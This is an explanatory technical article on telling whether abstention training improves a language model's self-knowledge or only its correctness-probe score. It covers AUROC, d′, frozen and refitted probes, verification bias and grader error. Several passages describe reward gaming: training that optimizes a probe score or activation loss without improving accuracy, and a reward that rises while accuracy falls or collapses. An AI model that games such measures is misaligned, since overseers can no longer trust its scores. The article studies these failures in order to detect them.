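# How to tell whether abstention training improved a model's self-knowledge or only its probe score

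## Correctness probes and their use in abstention training

Large language models state false answers as fluently as true ones. Abstention training teaches a model to decline, usually by saying "I don't know", when it would otherwise get a question wrong. Many versions rely on a correctness probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is, or will be, correct. Researchers use these probes both to build the training and to check whether it worked. They hope to improve the model's self-knowledge, which is its ability to tell the questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. A probe score may rise after training because self-knowledge improved, but it can also rise for other reasons.

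### Activations, probes and labels

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector for each token, typically several thousand numbers long. These numbers are the activations. A linear probe turns one such vector into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. If w·h + b is 2, p is about 0.88. If it is 0, p is 0.5, and the points where p = 0.5 form a flat boundary (a hyperplane) between predicted successes and predicted errors. Researchers fit w and b without changing the model. They give it a batch of questions, store h for each one, grade the answers, and use logistic regression to predict from h whether each answer was right.

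Grades should come from gold labels, which judge each answer against a trusted reference rather than relying on the model or the probe. For example, if the question is which country Hungerford is in and the reference answer is the United Kingdom, "Hungary" gets a 0.

That label describes the model at least as much as the question. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama3-8B-Instruct answered 65.6 percent of a set of TriviaQA questions correctly and Qwen3-8B answered 54.7 percent, so on at least a tenth of those questions the Llama model was right and the Qwen model was not. The Qwen model scored higher on a set of science exam questions.

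Two checkpoints of one model can differ in the same way. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct only on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, so the training should have added little new knowledge. Yet the probability the model gave the right option rose on 69 percent of the multiple-choice exam questions where it had started below 50 percent. A higher probability doesn't guarantee a right answer, but some of these questions presumably went from unknown to known. If a training set had fixed "I don't know" as the target for those questions at the start, it would now train the model to abstain on questions it can answer.

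### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

Suppose a probe gives four questions the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the model gets the 0.9 and the 0.6 right.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. This example has four pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and the probe scores the correct answer higher in three of them, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

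Scores are calibrated if they can be read as probabilities, so the model should get about 70 percent of the questions scored 0.7 right. Calibration can easily change without affecting the AUROC. Halving every score in the example changes the calibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.75.

A threshold is the score below which the model abstains, or below which the probe predicts an error. With the threshold at 0.65, the model answers two of the four questions and gets one wrong. At 0.8, it answers only one, correctly. Raising the threshold reduces the error rate among its answers from one half to zero without changing the ranking.

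Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is not known, for example replying "I don't know" to the Hungerford question. How often a model abstains strongly affects the usual scores. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two hypothetical models. One answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while the other answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. The first model makes false statements on 0.05 percent of all questions, against 8 percent for the second, but it also gives far fewer correct answers. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline.

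Probes do fairly well by these measures on factual questions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read activations at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer. They used an even simpler method than logistic regression. They subtracted the average activation for questions the model got wrong from the average for those it got right, then scored new questions by their position along the resulting direction. Fitted on TriviaQA, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.826 for Llama 3.3 70B on held-out trivia. The same probe scored 0.499, about chance, on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. A probe's score on one kind of question therefore may not hold for others.

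Some of a probe's score can also come from surface features. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, but prompt length alone gave 0.657. A linear probe is also not always enough. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a small neural network did no better than a linear probe, or only marginally better, under standard decoding, but for GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort it reached 0.76 and the linear probe 0.64. A weak linear score can therefore mean that the information is still there but is no longer in a form that a linear probe can read.

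### Three ways an internal signal enters training

Abstention training needs information about what a model does and doesn't know. If that information comes from inside the model, researchers can use it to sort training questions into "answer" and "decline", to set the reward in reinforcement learning, or to define a loss on the activations themselves.

An and colleagues' method, GeoDe, uses a probe to sort training questions. They asked the initial model 10,000 TriviaQA questions, graded the answers and fitted a logistic-regression probe to final-layer activations. They then ran the probe on the remaining training questions, nearly 78,000, and kept the 25 percent farthest from the decision boundary, measured as |w·h + b| / ‖w‖. If the probe predicted a correct answer, the training target was the reference answer. If it predicted an error, the target was "I don't know". They then applied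 ordinary fine-tuning. Gold labels were used to train the probe, but the probe alone determined which of the fine-tuning questions the model should decline.

The reason for discarding the rest is noise. Near the boundary lie lucky guesses and answers that failed on formatting, and in the nearest tenth of the questions the probe's own AUROC fell below 0.6. An and colleagues measured success with a reliability score that combines two things: answering what the initial model got right and declining what it got wrong. These are the TriviaQA results for Qwen3-8B:

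| How the training questions were sorted | Reliability score |
|---|---|
| Graded answers, no filter | 75.0 |
| Probe labels, no filter | 73.3 |
| Probe labels, nearest 25 percent | 73.2 |
| Probe labels, farthest 25 percent (GeoDe) | 77.6 |
| Only questions with ten sampled answers all right or all wrong | 76.2 |

For this model the gain seems to come from the filtering, since probe labels without it did worse than graded answers. On the Llama model, unfiltered probe labels did slightly better than graded answers (75.7 against 74.4). The filter in the last row uses no activations and still gets within 1.4 points.

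An and colleagues based this score on the trained model's answers and refusals, which is to their credit. But they count a question as "known" if the initial model knew the answer, and their scoring table has no cell for questions that the initial model got wrong and the trained model gets right. Given the drift that Zhu and colleagues observed, such questions might not be rare.

Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) introduced the unfiltered use of probe labels in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*. They had models write biographies and other long texts, split the texts into single claims, and fine-tuned only on claims that a probe rated as true. If no claims in a text remained, the training target was a refusal. This raised the share of supported claims in Mistral-7B-Instruct's biographies from 29.6 percent to 76.6 percent. Filtering the same kind of text with an external fact-checking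 model instead raised it to 69.5 percent.

A model's confidence in its own answer can replace the probe as the sorting signal. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) measured confidence as the average log-probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. They set "I'm not sure" as the training target for low-confidence questions and the model's own answer for the others, without using correctness labels. Across six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, they detected no difference in error rate between this recipe and the same recipe run on graded answers, at roughly equal refusal rates. But the signal misses confident mistakes, which made up 36 percent of all items. In training, such answers become targets, so the recipe reinforces them.

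In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes on the untrained model's activations to score how well a model retracts or corrects its doubtful claims, and used those scores as the reward. In *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead applied a loss to activations, retraining part of one layer to push the activations for known and unknown questions apart. Changing activations does not guarantee a change in behavior. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) tried a similar auxiliary loss on models that answer questions about images, and the loss alone did not overcome their bias toward answering.

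### Training on graded answers

Other methods use graded answers instead of internal signals. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had the model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the reference. They then fine-tuned it to add "I am sure" where the two matched and "I am unsure" where they did not. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, and most later papers that use R-Tuning as a baseline use this variant. The labels are based on the answers of one checkpoint, so they can become inaccurate as training changes the model.

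*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by grading the model's current answers throughout training. It samples several responses to each question, gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and shifts the model toward responses that score above their group's average. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for an attempt and 0 for abstaining, so it should abstain whenever p is below 0.5. *TIAR* (2026) derives this fixed threshold and criticizes it for ignoring how hard the questions are.

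TruthRL cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers from 53.1 to 20.5 percent of questions, averaged over four benchmarks without document retrieval, while correct answers fell only slightly, from 32.1 to 31.0 percent. R-Tuning reduced wrong answers to 33.5 percent, but correct answers fell to 19.9 percent. Even with gold labels, which questions count as unknown depends on the grading rule. For the R-Tuning baseline, Wei and colleagues labeled a question unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, whereas the original R-Tuning required only one wrong answer.

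Even when training uses gold labels, it can be unclear what the model learned. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared TruthRL with its starting model, which they gave no further training. They used an external threshold on semantic entropy, a measure of how much several sampled answers disagree in meaning, to decide when the starting model should decline, and set it so that both models declined equally often. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the starting model would have answered 84.3 percent incorrectly, compared with 84.6 percent of those declined using the threshold. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

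### Why the training signal is weak evidence afterwards

When a probe has sorted the fine-tuning data, the trained model's refusals should line up closely with low probe scores, because the training targets came from those scores. If the probe wrongly gave a question a low score, the model has learned to decline something it could have answered, and this error does not lower the agreement. The confident mistakes in the experiment by Asaria and colleagues show the reverse error, because a check based on the same token confidence would pass every one of them.

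Probe-based rewards and activation losses add a more direct problem, because training then favors any change that raises the score or lowers the loss, whether or not accuracy improves. Yang and colleagues report wider separation between known and unknown questions as a sign of clearer knowledge boundaries, but their loss itself produces that separation. They also report fewer wrong answers, which is stronger evidence.

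Even a refitted probe can give a misleading score if its training labels count abstentions as errors. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" replies as incorrect when they fitted their probe, and these replies received the lowest scores, below ordinary wrong answers. This does little harm in a model that rarely abstains. In a model trained to abstain often, the probe could earn a high AUROC largely by detecting that the model is about to abstain, which reveals little about whether its answer would have been wrong.

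Researchers already guard against the equivalent problem with language-model judges. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used one judge during training and a different one for the test, so that a model that had learned to exploit the first judge's errors would gain less from them. A probe that supplied labels, a reward or a loss during training should be kept at least as separate from the test, for example by scoring the test with gold labels for answers that were not used in training.

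## What can make a probe score improve

A probe score can improve in several senses after abstention training. The AUROC may rise, the average scores for right and wrong answers may move further apart, or the model's refusals may match low scores more closely. At least six things can produce such a result, and only the first is a gain in self-knowledge:

1. The model separates the questions it can answer from those it can't better than before.
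2. It abstains more often but is no better at choosing what to decline.
3. It acts more on knowledge of its limits that it already had.
4. Its activations moved during training, and the probe still reads the old positions.
5. The training loss itself created the separation that the probe measures.
6. The model's accuracy changed, so labels collected before training are partly wrong.

Several of these can be true of the same training run.

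### Knowing more, refusing more, and using what was there

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, produced both a gain in discrimination and a pure change of threshold in the same four models. They asked the models whether a tool suits a situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and computed how much the tool would help on a scale from −3 to +3. They fitted a curve to each model's share of "Yes" answers against this score. The slope shows how well the model distinguishes helpful tools from harmful ones, and the point where the curve crosses one half shows how helpful a tool must be for the model to answer "Yes" half the time.

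To move the threshold alone, the researchers added a direction to the activations that made "Yes" more likely, then trained a copy of the model to give the same answers without it. In Qwen3-8B, the crossing point moved from 2.33 to −2.11, while the slope did not change significantly (0.47 to 0.55). Accuracy still rose from 60 to 64 percent, because the model had been too reluctant to say "Yes". On other benchmarks, where some models were already too ready to act, the same training tended to lower accuracy. When the researchers trained on correct labels instead, the slope rose in all four models and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points. That gain did not carry over to other benchmarks, so a real improvement in discrimination can be limited to the task used in training.

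These experiments concern when to act. When the decision is whether to refuse, moving the threshold can sacrifice many correct answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) attached a probe to a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images, and replaced the answer with "none of the above" whenever the probe's score was too low. At the probe's default threshold, the system declined 92.16 percent of the unanswerable questions and lost 298 correct answers. At a threshold chosen to protect correct answers, it declined 74.05 percent and lost 8. Both results came from the same model and probe, so the ranking of the questions did not change.

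More frequent abstention can also raise the AUROC of a probe whose labels count abstentions as errors.

With trained models, it is harder to tell how much of the change comes from a shift in the abstention threshold. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, reports that fine-tuning for abstention increased correct abstentions and reduced attempts at answerable questions in every model it tested. One of these models, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 395 answerable questions, on which its base model had an answer accuracy of 43.2 percent. Other models averaged 65.7 percent on those questions and 68.5 percent on all answerable questions, so the declined questions were only slightly harder for them than answerable questions overall. However, Trust-Align learned to abstain when the documents lack the answer, which is different from abstaining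 when the model doesn't know it.

A model can also have a usable signal about its limits that doesn't affect its choices. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small mathematical example that applies here. Suppose a model scores two options and picks the higher. "Answer" always scores 0. "Abstain" scores −2 when the model knows the answer and −1 when it doesn't. The model never abstains, even though the "abstain" score perfectly separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Training that added 1.5 to the "abstain" score on every question would make the model abstain exactly when it doesn't know the answer, without adding any knowledge.

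Something similar may explain a result in *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026). Training Qwen3-4B on a single problem raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 47.0 to 86.1 percent, while its internal detection of missing information stayed the same. A change like this makes a model more useful and makes its refusals agree more closely with the probe, but the probe could already detect the signal before training.

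### Changes in the activations, the loss and the labels

Researchers fit a frozen probe before training and apply it unchanged to the trained model. For a refitted probe, they fit a new one on the trained model's activations, with new gold labels for its answers. The two can disagree because a probe's score, w·h + b, depends on where the activations lie as well as on what they encode. If training shifts every activation by the same amount, the frozen probe's AUROC stays the same, but the number of questions below its threshold can change. Uneven shifts can raise or lower the AUROC.

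In most published cases, frozen probes get worse. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a correction fitted without labels restored them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that retraining safety and privacy probes after fine-tuning recovered most of their lost performance. But a frozen probe can also improve by accident. If training pushes activations toward the probe's "error" side on questions the model is about to decline, the probe's scores will match the refusals better, whether or not those refusals are well chosen.

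With an activation loss, such as the one Yang and colleagues used, the push is deliberate. *From Knowing to Abstaining* shows what can happen when such a push gets too strong. One term in its loss widens the gap between the scores for "answer" and "abstain" at the moment the model chooses. Without this term, accuracy on the choice was 74.33 percent. The results for three weights on the term were:

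| Weight | Accuracy (percent) | Share of questions needing abstention that the model declined (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82.33 | 83.33 |
| 1.0 | not listed | 66.67 |
| 2.0 | 75.67 | 61.33 |

A moderate push helped, but a stronger one made the model too willing to answer. A loss can also remove information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that when activations are trained to resemble what a probe can reconstruct from them, they lose whatever the probe cannot recover. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained a model's adapters and a probe together. The resulting score followed output consistency more than accuracy on unfamiliar topics. Output consistency is how concentrated a model's answers to one question are on a single option, right or wrong.

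Labels go out of date because training changes what a model can answer, as in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. This can happen without any training on abstention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues rewarded three models only for correct answers, and the models' accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points across all the benchmarks. They also swept a threshold on each of several confidence scores to vary the share of questions answered, and averaged the error rate over all possible shares. This average fell in 28 of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and score. In many of those the AUROC had fallen too, so the gain from better answers had outweighed the loss from worse discrimination.

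### What Goodhart's law covers

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. In abstention training, the goal is self-knowledge and the proxy is the probe score.

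Goodhart's law applies most directly when the training loss itself created the separation in activations that the probe measures. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades without improving their learning. A loss that acts on activations can likewise change the probe score without changing how well the model knows its limits.

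Training can shift a model's activations so that the score from a probe fitted earlier no longer tracks accuracy. This is a Goodhart effect if the shift happened because training rewarded a high probe score. But ordinary fine-tuning can cause the same shift without using the probe, and then it isn't a Goodhart effect, because the score was never a target.

The law also applies when researchers use a probe to choose between checkpoints. If they save twenty and keep the one with the best score, they select partly for self-knowledge and partly for lucky measurement error. If the real differences and the errors are normally distributed with equal variance, only about half of the winner's lead over the average is likely to be real. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new questions gives a fairer estimate.

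The other explanations don't depend on Goodhart's law. A model can abstain more, use knowledge it already had or become more accurate without anyone optimizing the probe score. But abstaining more can be a Goodhart effect on a different measure. If the target is accuracy on answered questions, a model can raise it just by answering fewer questions.

Optimizing a measure too far can be useless for the goal or harmful to it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by extreme amounts. The results for the loss weights above look more like the strong version because accuracy fell after its peak, although even at a weight of 2.0 it was slightly higher than without the loss term.

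### Separating discrimination from the refusal rate

Signal detection theory can distinguish better refusals from more frequent ones. Dong and colleagues give an example of why a single accuracy figure can't do this. On a benchmark about when to call a tool, two models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

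For refusals, the measure of discrimination is:

d′ = z(share of would-be errors refused) − z(share of would-be correct answers refused)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. It gives 0 for a share of 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. The theory assumes that each question causes some amount of doubt and that the model refuses when the doubt exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that doubt is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation, for would-be errors and would-be correct answers. Under these assumptions, d′ is the difference between the average doubt for the two kinds of question, measured in standard deviations. Moving the threshold changes the share of each kind that the model refuses but does not change d′. If the model refuses both kinds equally often, d′ is 0.

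To calculate the shares, evaluators need to know how the model would have answered the questions it declined. They get this by telling the model to answer those questions, and its responses are called forced answers.

Take 1,000 questions, of which the model would get 600 right and 400 wrong. Before training it refuses 30 of the 600 and 70 of the 400, or 5 percent and 17.5 percent. Since z(0.175) is −0.93 and z(0.05) is −1.64, d′ is about 0.71. After training it refuses 300 questions. Here are three ways that could turn out:

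| | Would-be correct answers refused | Would-be errors refused | Accuracy on answered questions | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 70 | 63.3% | 33% | 0.71 |
| Only the threshold moved | 120 | 180 | 68.6% | 22% | 0.72 |
| Real gain in discrimination | 60 | 240 | 77.1% | 16% | 1.53 |
| Refusal at chance | 180 | 120 | 60.0% | 28% | 0 |

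A model's accuracy on the questions it answers can rise without any gain in self-knowledge when only its threshold for answering changes. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) raised this accuracy by more than 5 points by prompting models to be more cautious, while their measure of discrimination, the Refusal Index, stayed fairly stable.

In the last row, the model refuses 30 percent of each kind of question, which is no better than refusing at random. Its wrong answers still fall from 33 to 28 percent of all questions. The model could also agree perfectly with a probe if the probe was at chance on these questions and training taught the model to decline the 300 with the lowest probe scores.

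Another tempting measure is the share of refused questions that the model would have got wrong. In the example this share is 70 percent before training and 60 percent when only the threshold moves, so it falls even though discrimination is unchanged. A model that declines more questions has to include some it is less doubtful about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore compare this share only between systems that answer equally often. For those, they split the error rate among given answers exactly:

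error rate = e/c − A − ((1 − c)/c) · D

Here e is the starting model's error rate when it answers every question, c is the share of questions the trained model answers, and D is the share of refused questions that the starting model would have got wrong. A is the number of errors the training corrected, minus the number of right answers it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. In the real-gain row, e is 0.4, c is 0.7, A is 0 and D is 0.8, which gives an error rate of 22.9 percent. For TruthRL, A was positive in all nine combinations of model and benchmark and averaged 5.07 percent.

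If training changes accuracy, old labels can also make d′ itself too high or too low. Suppose the trained model in the real-gain row could now correctly answer 80 of the 240 would-be errors it refuses. With the old labels, d′ is still 1.53. With fresh labels, the model refuses 140 of the 680 questions it could answer correctly and 160 of the other 320, so d′ is about 0.82 and most of the apparent gain is gone. If the 80 newly known questions were instead among those the model answers, fresh labels would raise d′ to about 2.03.

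Starting accuracy also complicates comparisons between models. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) reports that models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy from answering only half the questions, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But their resulting accuracy depended mainly on their starting accuracy.

In the example, the standard error of d′ is about 0.11 before training and 0.09 after, so a change of less than roughly 0.3 could be chance. The value of d′ is undefined if the model refuses none or all of either kind of question. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses a standard correction for these cases. A common one adds 0.5 to the number of questions refused and 1 to the total.

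The assumption of equal spread matters more. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) fits a version of the theory that allows unequal spread. Suppose doubt has a standard deviation of 1 for would-be correct answers and 1.3 for would-be errors, and averages 1 unit higher for the errors. Lowering the threshold until the model refuses 20 percent of would-be correct answers instead of 5 percent would then reduce d′ from about 1.15 to 0.96, with no change in what the model knows. Measuring refusals at several levels of caution can reveal this effect, which a single pair of refusal rates would hide.

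### What each explanation predicts

Better self-knowledge and better use of existing knowledge can both raise d′, so evaluators can't tell them apart from behavior alone. Refitting the probe helps, because its AUROC should rise only if the activations contain more information about correctness or encode it in a form that is easier for the probe to extract. The table assumes that evaluators grade the trained model's answers anew, including forced answers, and test probes on held-out questions.

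| Explanation | Fresh gold labels | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model separates known from unknown better | Confirm the better score | AUROC may rise or fall | AUROC rises | d′ rises if the model acts on the signal |
| It abstains more at the same discrimination | Show higher accuracy on answered questions, but no better ranking | AUROC about the same | AUROC about the same | More refusals, same d′ |
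| It acts more on knowledge it already had | Show that refusals catch more errors at the same refusal rate | AUROC about the same | AUROC about the same | d′ rises |
| Its activations moved and the probe was left behind | Show that the old probe's scores follow correctness less well | AUROC below that of the refitted probe | AUROC close to its level before training | No particular change |
| The loss created the separation | Show no better ranking despite the wider gap | Scores may be far apart, with no gain in AUROC | No gain in AUROC | d′ the same or lower |
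| Accuracy changed and the old labels are wrong | Disagree with the old labels | AUROC depends on which labels evaluators use | AUROC may differ from the result with old labels | Accuracy with forced answers changes, and d′ depends on the labels |

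## Checking the probe against held-out correct answers

The most direct way to check whether a probe still tracks a model's accuracy is to grade the model's current answers and compare the grades with the probe's scores. Evaluators can do this during training if they have set aside enough questions with known answers.

### Running the check

1. Before training, set aside questions with reference answers. Do not use them to fit the probe, to choose its layer or threshold, or to train the model.
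2. At each checkpoint, put all of these questions to the current model. Store its answers and the activations that the probe reads.
3. Grade the answers against the references.
4. Compute the AUROC of the probe's scores against the grades. For calibration, sort the questions into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of questions the model got right.
5. Plot the AUROC, the calibration error and the model's accuracy over the course of training, next to the probe score that training optimizes.

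Held-out questions can leak into the probe in small ways. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses a probe to supply the reward, kept held-out answers out of every choice, including the averages used to standardize the activations. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tests a newly fitted probe at every checkpoint on 240 held-out cases. But it chose the probe's layer by held-out accuracy on the untrained model, which slightly inflates the starting accuracy and makes any later decline look slightly larger. Its labels also record whether an answer can be derived at all, not whether the model's answer is correct.

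If the optimized score rises while its agreement with the grades stays flat or falls, the probe has probably decoupled from correctness. AUROC alone can miss this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If all the scores rise but their order and the model's accuracy stay the same, the change shows up only in calibration.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Someone who watched only the reward would have thought the model was improving. That reward did not come from a probe, but a probe score can mislead in the same way.

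### Labels that go out of date

Grading only the original model and reusing those labels at every checkpoint favors outdated probes. Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 held-out questions right, and after training it gets those and another 100 right. If a frozen probe has an AUROC of 0.85 on the old labels and still scores the 100 newly correct answers like wrong ones, its AUROC on fresh labels is 0.80. A refitted probe that scores them like other right answers might reach 0.85 on fresh labels, but it would get only 0.76 on the old ones, lower than the frozen probe.

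Out-of-date labels can also harm training. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewarded a math model for matching the majority of its own sampled answers. In one experiment, they took this vote once for 1,024 problems and then made 1,024 updates with the same rewards. The reward reached its maximum while accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. This deliberately extreme setup reused old answers as well as old votes, but making 64 updates per batch instead of one also caused collapse within 20 steps.

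### Questions the model declines

When a model refuses a question, there is no answer to grade. If evaluators leave these questions out, they may remove mostly errors that the probe ranked correctly.

Take a model that would get 60 percent of questions right, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 whose scores are normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers. Suppose training teaches the model to decline the 30 percent of questions with the lowest scores and changes nothing else. The AUROC then depends on what evaluators do with the refusals:

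| Treatment of refused questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.72 |
| Grade the answers the model would have given | 0.80 |
| Count them as errors | 0.89 |

Evaluators who leave out refusals would conclude that the probe got worse, while those who count refusals as errors would conclude that it improved. Leaving out refusals would cause no bias if the model declined questions at random.

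Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when only patients who test positive get the reference test, researchers overestimate the share of sick patients the test catches and underestimate the share of healthy patients it clears. Statistical corrections exist, but they work poorly when there are few false negatives.

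Evaluators can force a language model to answer every question it declined. *I-CALM* (2026) does this and also measures what share of all the correct answers, including the forced ones, the model gave voluntarily.

In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B got 10.94 percent of its answers right when forced to answer, compared with 53.84 percent when it answered freely. This suggests it tended to refuse questions it would have gotten wrong, but the model worked from retrieved documents and had learned to decline when they lacked the answer.

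Forced answers aren't always so inaccurate. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on two-answer questions for which they had previously chosen "Unknown". Without that option, the models got about 66 percent right, where guessing would give 50. When asked to explain their abstentions, the models attributed at least 94.6 percent of them to unanswerable questions. Some of the abstentions came from the prompt rather than a lack of knowledge, so it would have been wrong to grade those as errors.

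The wording that forces an answer can change the model's accuracy, for example by cutting its reasoning short. A simple control is to add the same wording to questions the model answers without being forced. If accuracy on those questions drops from 75 to 68 percent, the forced answers probably also understate how many of the declined questions the model could answer correctly.

The wording that forces an answer also changes the model's activations. If a probe reads the end of the question, evaluators can take its score from the ordinary prompt and use the forced answer only for grading. A probe that reads the answer itself has to run on the forced answer, so evaluators should report those results in a separate row. Behavioral measures such as the Refusal Index use no probe but also depend on forced answers.

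Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a refusal. In *MARO* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, a language-model judge agreed with human verdicts on refusal in only 45 of 80 cases, while a set of simple rules agreed in 67. One system hardly ever refused outright, but usually acknowledged that information was missing and then supplied related information. Counting these responses as answers rather than abstentions makes the system appear confidently wrong instead of correctly abstaining.

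### Errors in the grades

Automatic graders make mistakes. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what happens when these mistakes have nothing to do with the score under test. Their result simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) · (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of answers graded right that really are right, and b is the share of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. Random grading errors pull the AUROC toward 0.5.

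How much grading errors lower the measured AUROC depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 and the grader mislabels 5 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the model is right 60 percent of the time, the measured AUROC is 0.77. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the measured AUROC is 0.70, because many of the answers graded wrong are actually right. The measured AUROC can therefore fall when a model becomes more accurate, even if the true AUROC stays the same.

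When the grader makes the same errors as the probe, the measured AUROC can instead be too high. For example, suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 on 600 right and 400 wrong answers. If 40 of the wrong answers get higher probe scores than any right answer, and the grader marks all 40 as right, the measured AUROC rises to 0.90, although only 4 percent of the grades are wrong.

This kind of error is likely when the grader also supplied the probe's training labels, because the probe may have learned the grader's mistakes. Prasad and colleagues derived their probes' labels from Google's Gemini and also used Gemini to grade how well the trained system dealt with its false claims. Shared errors could have inflated the results, although nothing in the experiment shows that they did.

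Answer length is a known source of shared error. Santilli and colleagues used length alone to measure uncertainty. It did about as well as serious methods when the graders compared wording or sentence embeddings with the reference, but it ranked last when a language model did the grading. The ranking of correctness probes also changed sharply with the grader.

Using a different grader for the final test helps, but two graders can still share biases. Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers and found that language-model judges agreed best with the human labels. They still recommend checking a judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

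Judges also differ from one another. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that the standard deviation of the AUROC could reach 0.04 with a single judge. They propose computing the AUROC separately for each of several judges and averaging the results. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

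### How many questions are enough

Even with perfect grades, the AUROC depends on which questions happen to be in the test. A standard formula by James Hanley and Barbara McNeil estimates its standard error:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of right answers, and n₀ is the number of wrong answers. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the probability that two random right answers both score above a random wrong one. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates the probability that a random right answer scores above two random wrong ones.

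If the probe's AUROC is 0.80 and 60 percent of the model's answers are correct, the standard error is about 0.043 with 100 questions and 0.014 with 1,000. The 95 percent interval is about 0.72 to 0.88 with 100 questions and 0.77 to 0.83 with 1,000. The standard error also grows when either correct or incorrect answers are scarce, rising to 0.019 if the model gets 900 of the 1,000 questions right. Verma recalls an evaluation on 36 samples whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500. At an AUROC of 0.80, 36 questions would give a standard error of about 0.07.

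Evaluators should test all checkpoints on the same questions. A set that happens to contain many easy-to-spot errors raises the AUROC at every checkpoint, and much of this effect cancels out when they subtract one checkpoint's AUROC from another's. For two estimates with equal standard errors and correlation r, the standard error of the difference is SE · √(2(1 − r)). With two separate sets of 1,000 questions, r is 0 and a change of up to about 0.04 could be due to chance. If using the same questions gives a correlation of 0.7, that limit falls to about 0.02.

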